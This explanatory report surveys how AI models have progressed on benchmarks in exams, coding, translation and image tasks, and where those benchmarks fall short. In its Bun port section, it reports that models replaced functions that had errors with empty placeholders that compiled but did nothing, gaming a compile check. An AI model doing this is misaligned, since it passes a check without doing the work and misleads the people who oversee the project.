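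Even if Anthropic's result holds up, it isn't superhuman by the definition used here. Several teenagers usually get full marks, as five did in 2025, so the contest cannot show whether a model is better than they are.

### What a pass shows about a model

A licensing exam for people can be short because examiners can assume many abilities without testing them. Practically every law graduate who can answer the legal questions can also count the objects in a photograph or follow a simple request, so a good mark is evidence of those abilities too. This inference may fail for a model, which might answer the legal questions correctly without being able to do the simpler tasks.

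GPT-3 was an early example of this. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave it the start of PEMDAS, the mnemonic American pupils use for the order of operations, it correctly supplied the rest. But when they gave it (1 + 1) × 2, it answered 3, although a pupil who can recite the rule can nearly always do that sum.

Current models still make such mistakes, though fewer of them. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from leading developers on 544 simple tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of a task.

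These tasks overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of five models had already failed. Also, 73% of the errors involved seeing what is in a picture, which few written exams require. Still, the same models score above 90% on graduate physics questions, while a person who counted mugs this unreliably would be unlikely to have a physics doctorate.

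Models and people also prepare for exams differently. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares the way developers tune their models for benchmark leaderboards to cramming. People cram too, but a law student who practises old papers has also spent years studying law, while a developer can aim a large amount of training at one style of question. Some of the resulting gain won't carry over to work that looks different.

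People also usually know when a question is beyond them, so exams rarely need to test for this. At the launch of Humanity's Last Exam, Phan and colleagues had the models state how confident they were in each answer. GPT-4o was right 2.7% of the time, and its typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 89 percentage points. If someone got nearly everything wrong in an oral exam while sounding certain, their certainty would worry the examiners more than the low mark.

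The scores still show that models can now answer very hard questions with definite answers, which they could not do in 2021. Phan and colleagues say that a high score on their own test would demonstrate expert-level performance on questions of that kind, but wouldn't by itself show that a model can do research.

In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, a post on GPT-6.2 Astra, Zvi finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wanted. That is one reviewer's judgement, although he reports that most of the feedback he saw was also negative. The graphs he lists from OpenAI's launch mainly cover longer work, such as programming, legal tasks and office automation.

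## Coding

Software tasks range from functions of a few lines to programs of half a million lines, and language models can complete much larger ones now than in 2021. Each size of task has its own tests, and a computer can grade nearly all of them by running the model's program. Coding scores therefore rarely depend on human graders, unlike scores for olympiad proofs.

### Single functions

OpenAI introduced Codex in July 2021 together with HumanEval, a test of 164 short Python programming problems. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) wrote the problems for *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* by hand because Codex had trained on public code from GitHub, a code-sharing site that already held solutions to many published exercises.

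Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. In one problem, the function must add 1 to every number in a list, and Codex got it right in about 90% of attempts. Another problem includes a function that scrambles text by rotating its letters in groups of three, and the model must write a function that unscrambles it. Codex did so in 0.5% of attempts.

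To grade an answer, a computer runs it on prepared inputs and compares the outputs with the correct ones. In the first problem, the list [1, 2, 3] has to become [2, 3, 4]. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 of these checks, called unit tests, per problem, and an answer has to pass all of them. Earlier benchmarks mostly compared the wording of the model's program with a reference solution, which works badly because programs that look very different can do the same thing. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did.

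The standard score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Testers generate *n* attempts, count the number *c* that pass, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain no correct one. Suppose that 3 out of 10 attempts pass. Then pass@1 is 30%. The ten attempts form 45 possible pairs, and 21 of these contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. By the same method pass@5 is 92%. The score for the whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

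*A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) reports that Codex scored 28.8% on pass@1, 46.8% on pass@10 and 72.3% on pass@100, though the abstract of the Codex paper gives 70.2% for 100 attempts. If all the problems had been equally hard for Codex, ten attempts would have solved 97% of them. The actual pass@10 score is much lower because Codex nearly always solved some problems and almost never solved others.

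A high pass@100 is also less useful than it looks, since someone has to pick the correct program out of the hundred. Codex-S, a version of Codex with extra training on functions known to work, solved 77.5% of the problems when Chen and colleagues used the unit tests to choose among its attempts, but only 44.5% when they chose the attempt to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Pass@1 is therefore the safer score for comparisons across years.

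GPT-3 scored 0% on HumanEval, so the series for general models starts at zero and Codex belongs with the specialised systems. Three years later, general models had overtaken Codex. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng et al., 2025) cites a pass@1 of 92% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general model from 2024. Some HumanEval problems are comparable to simple job interview questions, so a competent programmer would presumably solve nearly all of them. The 92% score suggests that models had reached ordinary professional level on very small tasks, but the test is too easy to show anything beyond that.

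### Contest problems

Programming contests are much harder, and human results are available for comparison. Contestants devise a method for solving a problem and submit a program, which has to pass hidden tests within a time limit. The best-known site, Codeforces, rates its contestants on a scale similar to Elo.

In February 2022, DeepMind reported that AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% in simulated entries to ten Codeforces contests, roughly level with the median contestant. For each problem, AlphaCode generated a huge number of programs and discarded those that failed the examples in the problem statement. It then grouped the rest by how they behaved and submitted at most ten. AlphaCode is another specialised system, built for such contests.

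General models took longer to reach that level. Zheng and colleagues, a group that included olympiad medallists, collected 584 problems from contests as they took place, before solutions appeared online. They gave each problem the rating of a contestant who would have a 50% chance of solving it. Problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those up to 3000 as medium, and the rest, which more than 99.9% of contestants cannot solve, as hard.

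GPT-4o, released in 2024, got a rating of 592, behind about 83% of human contestants. Relative to the field, it was probably weaker than AlphaCode had been two years earlier. The best model in the study was OpenAI's o4-mini, a reasoning model, on its high setting. With one attempt per problem and no tools, it solved 83.1% of easy problems, 53.5% of medium ones and none of the hard ones. Its rating of 2116 was in the top 1.5%.

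The models did best on problems where they could apply a known technique, and worst on those where the solution depended on noticing something. In one such problem, Alice and Bob take turns repainting neighbouring cells in a row of red and blue cells, and the program has to work out who wins. Once the solver notices that a certain table of values eventually repeats every 34 entries, the program takes only about twenty lines. Most models' ratings were below 1500 on problem types like this.

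Three months later, in September 2025, OpenAI announced that its system had solved all 12 problems at the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) within the five-hour time limit. The best human team, three university students sharing one computer, solved 11. OpenAI's system got 11 problems right on the first submission and needed nine submissions for the hardest.

By the definition used here, that is a superhuman result for this one contest. OpenAI combined GPT-5 with an unreleased experimental model, which chose the programs to submit and solved the hardest problem, so the result doesn't mean that publicly available models had improved that much since June. GPT-5 alone has a rating of 2176 on LiveCodeBench Pro, only 60 points above o4-mini.

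The newest ratings are much higher. Codesota's *LiveCodeBench Pro*, a leaderboard compiled from published results, lists Gemini 3 Pro at 2439 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, at 2887. The best humans are rated about 3800. By the Elo formula, o4-mini has a 0.6% chance of solving a problem rated 3000, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out ten months later, has a 34% chance.

The harness can improve this performance a great deal. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the same Gemini model solved 218 of 222 Codeforces problems when many copies worked together and could run their code. The paper converts this into a rating of 4263, above any human. That rating is somewhat uncertain because it uses the paper's own estimates of problem difficulty and depends heavily on four failures. The comparison with humans is also inexact, because contestants work alone and under a time limit.

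Results from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils, show the same trend. *Humanity's Last Code Exam* (2025) compared models with the medal thresholds of past olympiads, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored high enough for five bronze medals and one silver. By October 2026, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra shared first place with perfect scores on the IOI test in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*. Both tests used problems from past contests, so the models' training data may have included some of the solutions.

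Easier programming-contest benchmarks no longer separate the best models. Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026) covers the older and easier relative of LiveCodeBench Pro. In September, its top seven models were within 2.3 points of one another, led by Claude Fable 5.1 with 90.5%. But a model can score above 90% on such a test and still fail half of a slightly harder one. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a method for making harder variants of problems that leading models almost always solve. GPT-5.4 fell from 94.8% on the original hard problems to 49.7% on the variants, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro fell from 83.7% to 23.2%. Part of the drop is by design, because the method keeps only variants that are difficult enough.

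### Repairs to real software

Contest programs are short and written from scratch, while most programmers spend their time changing large existing programs. In October 2023, researchers from Princeton and the University of Chicago introduced SWE-bench to test this kind of work. They built its 2,294 tasks from the public history of 12 Python projects.

Suppose that a user of a charting program reports that it draws dates in the wrong order. A developer fixes the fault and adds a test that checks the order. The researchers turn this into a task in four steps:

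1. They find the report, the accepted fix and the new test in the project's history.
2. They restore the code to its state just before the fix.
3. They run the tests on both versions, and keep the task only if at least one test fails before the fix and passes after it.
4. They give the model the report and the old code, but not the fix or the new test.

The model succeeds if its change makes the failing test pass without breaking tests that passed before. It doesn't have to make the same change as the developer.

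Claude 2 had the best result in 2023, solving 1.96% of the tasks. The score was low partly because a simple search program chose which files the model saw, and the model had to write its change without running any code. Later harnesses let models look through the code themselves, run it and correct their mistakes.

The test changed as well. In 2024 OpenAI had programmers screen the tasks and published 500 of the better ones as SWE-bench Verified. Kaliaperumal gives a series for this version:

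| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.0% |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 72.5% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.8% |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.0% |

The rise is real, but its exact shape is uncertain because the series mixes developers' own results with independent ones. A line from Claude 2's 1.96% to the 97% of July 2026 would also combine scores from two sets of tasks and several kinds of harness. Audits have found faulty tasks even in the Verified set, so scores this close to the maximum are hard to interpret.

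The top scores on SWE-bench Verified are also too close to rank the models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.2% and Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%, a gap well within the range of chance. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, Fable 5 led Sol by 80.0% to 64.6%.

AI models score lower on other kinds of software. On the Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive*, Google's list of results for work on Android phone apps, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, solved 40% of 30 tasks. With so few tasks, the range of error is 24% to 56%, but even the upper end is far below the SWE-bench scores.

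### Long tasks at the command line

A model working as an agent uses a computer and takes many steps until it decides it has finished. Terminal-Bench tests agents at the command line, where people control a computer by typing instructions. Each task has its own isolated computing environment, a human-checked solution, and tests for the final result, according to the Terminal-Bench website. The tasks include configuring networks, analysing data and doing scientific work.

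The organisers have replaced the test several times as models caught up with it.

| Version | Tasks | Best score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version | 80 at launch | 43.2% (May 2025) | Claude Opus 4 |
| 2.1 | 89 | 87.6% (October 2026) | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 3.0 | 74 | 34.4% (at launch, 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.0 | 66 | 67.2% (November 2026) | Kimi K3.1 Pro |

The first score comes from a Terminal-Bench (2025) news post, the second from Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026), and the third from the Terminal-Bench launch page for version 3.0. The newest score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark*. Gemini 4 Carbon is second on that benchmark with 65.2%, and GPT-6.2 Astra is third with 64.1%. A score of 67% on 66 tasks has a standard error of 5.8 points, so any of the top three models could be the best.

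The best score on version 4.0 is nearly double the best on version 3.0, partly because the test changed. According to the Terminal-Bench announcement of version 4.0, the organisers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 others and gave models a flat limit of eight hours per task. GPT-5.6 Sol's 34.4% is equivalent to about 25 of the 74 original tasks. Removing the eight tasks would raise its score to 38.6% at most, even if it had failed all of them. The repairs and the longer time limit may have added more. The organisers regard the change as requiring models to be retested.

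### The Bun port

The largest coding job with a detailed public account involved a real program, Bun, rather than a benchmark. Bun runs and packages code in JavaScript and TypeScript, the main languages of websites, and has over 22 million downloads a month. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version in a language called Zig, which requires programmers to release memory once the program no longer needs it. Mistakes in doing this had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, catches many such mistakes before the program runs.

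*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated Bun's 535,496 lines into Rust in 11 days in May 2026, with one engineer supervising. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

Up to 64 copies of the model worked at the same time. One copy translated a file, two more looked for faults in the translation, and another corrected them. The reviewing copies saw the changed code but not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. The first full translation would not start until the models had fixed about 16,000 errors. In the first complete run of the tests, 972 test files failed. Two days later, only 23 were still failing.

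Sumner's own contribution was considerable. He chose the new language, decided to translate everything at once, and kept the old program's structure. Before the work began, he spent about three hours working out rules with the model for translating Zig into Rust, then tried them on three of the 1,448 files. He monitored the work for most of the 11 days. When copies of the model overwrote each other's work, he changed their instructions. He also read much of the code and decided when it was good enough to adopt.

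The old program specified in full what each part of the new one should do, so the models didn't have to design a program of that size. Sumner's team had also written a test suite for Bun with over a million separate checks. The suite was in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without changes. Few projects start with a complete working example and such thorough tests, and a new program has neither.

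The new version passed all of these tests but still had 19 known regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and not in the new one. In one case, a Zig instruction ran in every build of the program, while the similar-looking Rust instruction was missing from the build for users. Sumner's team has fixed all 19.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which makes the model and bought Bun in December 2025, so he isn't a neutral witness. Willison (2026), an outside programmer and blogger, searched his copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and found the version number of an unreleased version of Bun. This supports Sumner's claim that the tool runs on the Rust version, but not his estimate of a year's work. A forecaster also can't calculate a success rate from this single success or put it on a trend line.

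### Why coding improved so fast

Coding has probably improved faster than most other work that language models do, and the main reason seems to be that a machine can check the results. Reinforcement learning requires a grade for each of a very large number of attempts. People are too slow and expensive to grade them all, but a computer can run tests on a program in seconds. Developers can also turn a project's past fixes into training tasks, just as SWE-bench turned them into test questions.

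In an early result, further training on code known to work raised Codex's pass@1 score from 28.8% to 37.7%. The resulting model, Codex-S, was trained to imitate correct examples rather than by reinforcement learning, but both methods depend on the ability to tell working code from broken code.

Checks also help while a model is working. An agent can run its program, read the error message and try again, as the copies of Claude did thousands of times in the Bun port. A business plan can't be tested this way.

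Checkable results can't fully explain the progress in coding, because a computer can determine the winner of a chess game just as easily, and general models are still well below grandmasters. Coding models also have a vast amount of public code to learn from. Codex trained on 159 gigabytes of Python alone. Companies pay for programming, which gives AI developers a strong reason to train for it. Mathematics with definite answers is just as easy to check and has improved at a similar pace, though the two can't be compared exactly without a common scale.

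Training against a check makes a model better at passing that check, which may differ from doing the job. During the Bun port, Sumner asked for every part of the program to compile (translate into a form the computer can run). The models replaced functions that had errors with empty placeholders, which compiled but did nothing. Sumner solved the problem by having the reviewing copies reject any workaround that needed a long comment to justify it, but a person had to notice the problem first.

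### Work that the tests leave out

*A Survey on Large Language Models for Code Generation* (2024) points out that grading by unit tests depends on how good the tests are and applies only to code that runs. Unit tests also can't fully measure the quality of code. A function may pass its seven or eight tests and still fail on an unusual input, contain a security hole or be too confusing for the next programmer to change safely.

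The tasks also begin after much of the work is done. In SWE-bench, a user has already noticed and described a fault, and a developer has already shown that a fix exists. On real projects, developers receive some requests that are vague, some that conflict and some that they ought to refuse. They have to find out what users need, decide what to build first and choose a design that will still make sense in five years. The scores also don't measure how much more a team of developers gets done with a model's help.

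FrontierCode 2.0, a newer test run by Artificial Analysis, has 132 private tasks in real projects and grades each change on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. This is a stricter standard than passing unit tests, because maintainers also care whether the code is readable and fits the rest of the program. But in each task, someone else has already decided what change to make.

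## Translation and image tasks

A computer can check a program by running it, but it can't check a translation or a picture drawn from a description that way, because most sentences can be translated, and most descriptions drawn, in many good ways. Testers rely instead on people's judgement, or on formulas designed to predict it. Questions about what a picture shows are easier to grade, since they usually have one right answer.

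### How testers score a translation

BLEU, a formula from 2002, measures how much a machine's translation overlaps with a human one, called the reference. It takes the share of the machine's single words that also occur in the reference (*p*₁), then the same share for runs of two, three and four words (*p*₂, *p*₃ and *p*₄), and combines them:

BLEU = *b* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4),

where *b* is 1 unless the translation is shorter than the reference, in which case it is lower. The result usually appears on a scale from 0 to 100.

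Suppose the reference is "the ship left the port at dawn" and the machine writes "the ship left the harbour at dawn". Six of its seven words match, as do four of six word pairs, two of five three-word sequences and one of four four-word sequences, giving a BLEU score of 49. This translation is fine, but the incorrect "the ship left the port at dusk" would score 81. Testers normally calculate BLEU over a whole test set, where some of these distortions cancel out, but a system that words things freely still loses points.

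COMET and similar learned metrics are neural networks trained on past human ratings. They take the original text and the translation, and in most versions a reference translation too, and predict the rating a person would give. They can treat "harbour" and "port" as synonyms, but they also make mistakes. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) used two reference-free learned metrics to pick the best of many candidate translations for each of 3,277 documents. About 145 of the picks were in the wrong language. Of the 198 translations that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian.

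Developers can also train a system to score well on a metric. At the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's main yearly competition, a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on automatic scores in all but one of the language pairs. Its developers had used a learned metric and an AI judge as training signals. But human raters placed it well below the leaders in several pairs, such as English to Japanese.

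The most careful human scores come from professional translators, who mark every error in a translation. Under the MQM protocol, they also label each error's type and severity, and a major error typically adds five penalty points and a minor error adds one. WMT now mostly uses a quicker protocol, ESA, in which raters mark the errors and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

Language models are now the best automatic substitute for these raters. *Hy-MT3* (2026), Tencent's report on its translation models, reproduces a WMT 2026 comparison in which 1 means perfect agreement with people. Gemini 3.6 Flash, used as a judge, reached 0.830. A 2022 version of COMET reached 0.736, hardly more than the 0.725 of a BLEU variant.

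### The parity claim of 2018

In March 2018, Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached human parity in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual raters had scored its sentences one at a time, and the scores did not differ significantly from those of professional translations.

Two groups re-examined the same translations that year. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk asked professional translators which of two versions conveyed the meaning better. On single sentences, the translators chose the machine version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, which was not a significant difference. On whole articles, they chose the human version 52% of the time and the machine version 37%. Some errors show up only when sentences are read together. In one article, for example, the system gave the same phone app three different names.

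Toral and colleagues found that half of the Chinese test sentences had themselves been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate again. On sentences first written in Chinese, raters preferred the human version. Professional translators also saw a wider gap between human and machine translations than non-experts did. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) later used MQM ratings of newer systems to confirm that professionals could tell the two apart. Those ratings agreed poorly with the ones WMT had collected partly from crowd workers.

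The system was the same throughout, so the date it reached human level depended entirely on who rated it and how much text they saw.

### From GPT-3 to general models

About 93% of the words in GPT-3's training text were English, and nobody trained it specifically to translate. OpenAI tested it in 2020 with 64 sample translations in the prompt. GPT-3 translated surprisingly well into English but much worse from English into other languages.

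| Direction | GPT-3, BLEU | Best dedicated system OpenAI found, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| French to English | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| German to English | 40.6 | 40.2 |
| English to French | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| English to German | 29.7 | 41.2 |
| English to Romanian | 21.0 | 38.5 |

OpenAI warned that the first two results probably didn't beat the true state of the art, because few researchers had competed on those tests.

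The leading translators at the time were dedicated systems. At WMT 2021, a multilingual model from Facebook ranked first by automatic scores in 10 of the 14 directions it entered. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) lists expert error scores (MQM) for the 2020 systems, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25. From English to German, the best human translation scored 0.75 and the best system 2.02. From Chinese to English, the scores were 3.43 and 5.03. Experts thus still saw a clear gap between human and machine translation shortly before 2021, in two of the best-resourced language pairs.

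By 2024, general models had overtaken most of the dedicated translation systems. *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet won in nine of 11 language pairs. The human translation was still in the top group after statistical tests in seven pairs.

A year later it was there in only six of 15 pairs, according to Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was in the winning cluster in 14 of 16 pairs, and matched or beat the human translation in ten of those. These are the ESA scores for some of the larger languages:

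| Direction (WMT 2025) | Human translation | Best system |
|---|---|---|
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 88.4 (Algharb) |
| English to Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| English to Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

Only the scores within a row are comparable, because each pair had its own raters.

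A human score of 70.5 leaves room for translations better than the references. Professionals produced the references, but without the repeated editing that a published novel or a sworn translation would get. A system that beats them outperforms a working translator's ordinary output, but superhuman performance, as defined here, requires beating the best translators.

The ratings may also miss many errors. For *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin et al., 2026), 13 professional translators re-rated part of the English–Russian material from WMT 2024 without time pressure. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage, compared with 34 seconds in the original evaluation, and found about seven times as many errors. Of the eight translations they rated, the single human one ranked first on the average of accuracy and fluency scores, with 83.94 against 83.87 for a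 system called Dubformer, but third by error points, behind Dubformer and Claude 3.5.

Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may already be more accurate than the human translator but still less fluent. Most of the researchers work at Yandex, whose own system was among the eight but finished in the lower half on the averaged score. The study covers one language pair, so the pattern may not hold for others.

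Kanojia and colleagues, who had entered the WMT 2026 competition, recalculated its ranking from the published human ratings, and human translation from scratch came first. This doesn't show that machines fell back, because human translations were available in only six of the 16 language pairs they studied. In three of those six, English into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, the human version had already won in 2025.

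In some pairs, a translator had corrected a machine's draft instead of translating from scratch. These post-edited versions came eighth when Kanojia and colleagues averaged over passages and second when they averaged over documents. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an AI judge that ranked the post-edited versions first and translations from scratch in the middle. Post-edited text stays closer to the original's sentence structure, and the judge may have penalised the freer choices that human raters liked. If so, a projection that used AI judges for the newest models would show machines passing human translators earlier than a projection based on human ratings.

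The difficulty of the source material matters too. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 88.6 on text-only documents, but 74.7 on those that came with a video or screenshots. Most of the documents in the second group were automatic transcripts of speech, which often contain errors.

### Languages with little written material

Models learn languages from text, and most of the world's languages have little text online. In the 2025 results, the models differed much more on these languages than on those with more text. From English to Czech, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 88.7 and Claude 4 scored 79.6. From English to Icelandic, Gemini scored 77.6 and Claude only 47.8, while the human translation scored 87.5. The human translation also led in Estonian, 83.1 to 78.8.

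In Bhojpuri, by contrast, Gemini scored 94.9 and the human translation 92.6. Bhojpuri has tens of millions of speakers in India and Nepal but little digital text, so models can evidently sometimes reach human level even when training text is scarce.

For Maasai, an East African language, even the human translation scored only 9.6 out of 100, and Gemini got 9.8. The systems often wrote Swahili instead of Maasai. The four raters also disagreed, with a correlation of only 0.17 between their scores. A human baseline this low suggests that something was wrong with the translation, the ratings or both, so Gemini's score doesn't show that it had reached human level.

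The newest scores for low-resource languages come from AI judges. *Hy-MT3* compares translation to and from English for a set of mostly well-resourced languages and for 64 lower-resource ones.

| Model | Mostly well-resourced languages | 64 lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 | 93.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 | 95.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 | 94.1 |
| Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model | 84.9 | 59.1 |

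The leading models now score almost as well on small languages as on large ones, but they may have seen the answers, because the test sentences come from FLORES-200, which has been public since 2022. The judges are also least reliable on small languages, where reliability matters most. Tencent's scoring method and an older AI-judge method gave GPT-6.1 Sol scores 3 points apart on the mostly well-resourced languages, but 20 points apart (92.1 and 71.8) on translation between Mandarin and Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese.

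Tencent's method averages the scores of two judges, one of which, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, also comes first in Tencent's overall table. Under the older method, which uses a different judge, it comes fourth and Claude Opus 5.5 comes first. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek favours its own translations, but a forecaster would be wise to avoid using a judge that is also one of the models being ranked.

### Recognising what is in a picture

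OpenAI released CLIP in January 2021, having trained it on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet. CLIP has two neural networks, one for pictures and one for text, that each turn their input into a list of numbers. Training pushes the lists for a picture and its own caption closer together than those for mismatched pairs. To identify a picture, CLIP compares it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and picks the closest. OpenAI calls this zero-shot classification, because the model needs no labelled examples of the test's categories.

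In ImageNet, the standard image classification test, a system must assign each photograph to one of 1,000 categories. CLIP scored 76.2%, about the same as ResNet-50, a well-known 2015 network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photographs. The best specialised systems of early 2021 scored about 90%.

OpenAI also compared CLIP with people on a test with 37 breeds of cats and dogs. Five people averaged 54% correct without seeing any examples, and 76% after seeing one picture of each breed. CLIP got 93.5%. The participants weren't breeders or vets and mostly lacked knowledge of breeds, so this result doesn't show that CLIP's vision is superhuman. CLIP scored only 88% on handwritten digits, which schoolchildren can read. It also mistook an apple for an iPod when OpenAI stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on it.

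The models of 2026 give written answers to questions about pictures, so naming the main object in a photograph is too narrow a test for them. MMMU, introduced in November 2023, has about 11,500 such questions from university exams and textbooks in 30 subjects. The pictures include circuit diagrams, medical scans, chemical structures and sheet music. A question might require reading the currents off a diagram and calculating a voltage.

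MMMU gave 900 of its questions to 90 final-year university students, three for each subject. The students could use textbooks but not the internet. The weakest of the three groups of results averaged 76.2%, the middle one 82.6% and the best 88.6%. MMMU calls these "expert" scores, although the students had not yet finished their degrees.

GPT-4V, the first GPT-4 model to accept images, scored 56% in 2023. OpenAI reported 78.2% for o1 in September 2024 and 84.2% for GPT-5 in August 2025. On this test, models went from far below the students to slightly above the middle group in less than two years.

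But models could answer some MMMU questions without looking at the picture, from the wording or by eliminating unlikely options. The makers of MMMU-Pro changed the test in three steps:

1. They removed questions that language models could usually answer from the text alone.
2. They raised the number of options from four to as many as ten, which made guessing less rewarding.
3. They made a second version of each question in which the text was part of a screenshot or photograph, so that the model had to read it there.

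GPT-4o scored 69.1% on MMMU but 51.9% on the harder MMMU-Pro. On MMMU-Pro, Google reported 81.0% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and OpenAI reported 81.2% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The difference is well within chance, so there was no measurable progress between the two results. MMMU-Pro estimates that students would score from 73.0% to 85.4%, with 80.8% in the middle, based on their answers to the original MMMU questions.

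### Counting, crossing lines and clocks

Models that did well on university questions often failed at much simpler ones. In mid-2024, researchers tested four leading models on BlindTest, a set of questions about plain geometric drawings. The tasks included counting how many times two lines cross, judging whether two circles overlap, identifying the circled letter in a word, and counting nested squares. The models averaged about 58%, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got roughly three quarters right. The researchers assumed that people would score 100%, which is plausible for such drawings, but they did not measure it.

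In 2025, another group tested whether models count what they see or recall what they know. They altered familiar pictures, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the three-stripe Adidas logo or an extra leg to an animal. Leading models counted correctly in about 17% of cases on average, and mostly gave the number in the original picture. They gave the right number of stripes for the ordinary logo, but they may have recalled it rather than counted.

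Clock faces are a harder case because people make mistakes on them too. ClockBench, from September 2025, uses 180 clocks with varied designs, some with Roman numerals or mirrored dials. People read 89.1% of them correctly, while the best of 11 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 13.3%. When people were wrong, they were typically out by a few minutes, compared with an hour for the best model. By spring 2026, according to Stanford University's AI Index, the best model could read clocks correctly about half the time, which is fast progress but still far behind people.

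Newer models still have this weakness, as their mistakes with the coffee mugs in *Humanity's First Exam* showed.

MMMU can hide this weakness because knowledge helps a model answer its questions. A model that recognises a standard circuit may work out the answer even if it misreads some of the lines. A forecast based on MMMU alone would therefore predict human-level vision too early. The perception tests need their own series, although each is so new that it has only a few data points.

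### Making pictures from descriptions

In January 2021, OpenAI published images from the first DALL·E, including armchairs shaped like avocados. The model had 12 billion parameters and produced images of 256 by 256 pixels. The published samples were better than its typical output, because for most prompts DALL·E made 512 images and OpenAI used CLIP to choose the best 32.

One of OpenAI's example prompts for DALL·E was "a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, blue shirt, and green pants", which required the model to draw every item and give each one the right colour. DALL·E could often do this for a few objects, but tended to mix up the colours as the number of objects grew.

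GenEval, a test from 2023, automates this kind of check. An object-detection program decides whether each picture contains, say, three clocks, or a red apple to the left of a green cup. Outsiders can't run the original DALL·E on it, but an open imitation called minDALL-E scored 23%. DALL·E 3, from 2023, scored 67%, and the image generator that OpenAI built into GPT-4o in 2025 scored 84%. The detector makes mistakes, especially on unusual styles, so scores near the top may partly measure how easily it recognizes what is in a picture. The prompts are also much shorter than a client's request to an illustrator would be.

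Text in pictures improved later than objects did. DALL·E could sometimes write a short word on a shop sign but usually got letters wrong. In 2022 Google asked four versions of its generator Parti, of different sizes, for a picture of a kangaroo holding a sign that says "Welcome Friends!". The version with 350 million parameters produced garbled marks, and the one with 20 billion spelled the sign correctly. By 2026 generators such as Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT Image 2 could produce posters and diagrams with whole paragraphs of mostly correct text, including in languages such as Chinese and Hindi. A spelling check could score this ability on a scale with a fixed maximum, and a human designer who copies the text carefully would score close to that maximum.

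Most comparisons of overall quality rely on votes. A voter sees two pictures made from the same prompt and picks the better one, and the organisers turn the votes into ratings like those used in chess. OpenAI used votes in 2021 to compare DALL·E with an earlier system, DF-GAN, on captions of everyday photographs. Five people judged each pair. The majority found DALL·E's picture more realistic in 90% of cases and closer to the caption in 93%.

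On the Elo scale, a 90% win rate is a lead of about 380 points. The lead is the same whether both systems draw badly or both draw well, because voters only choose the better of two pictures. A chart of ratings from 2021 to 2026 could show a steady climb, but it would have no line for human level because no illustrator or photographer took part. Organisers could add that line by entering human pictures for the same prompts. Its height would depend on whom they hired and how much time they allowed for each picture, just as the human score in translation depends on the translator.

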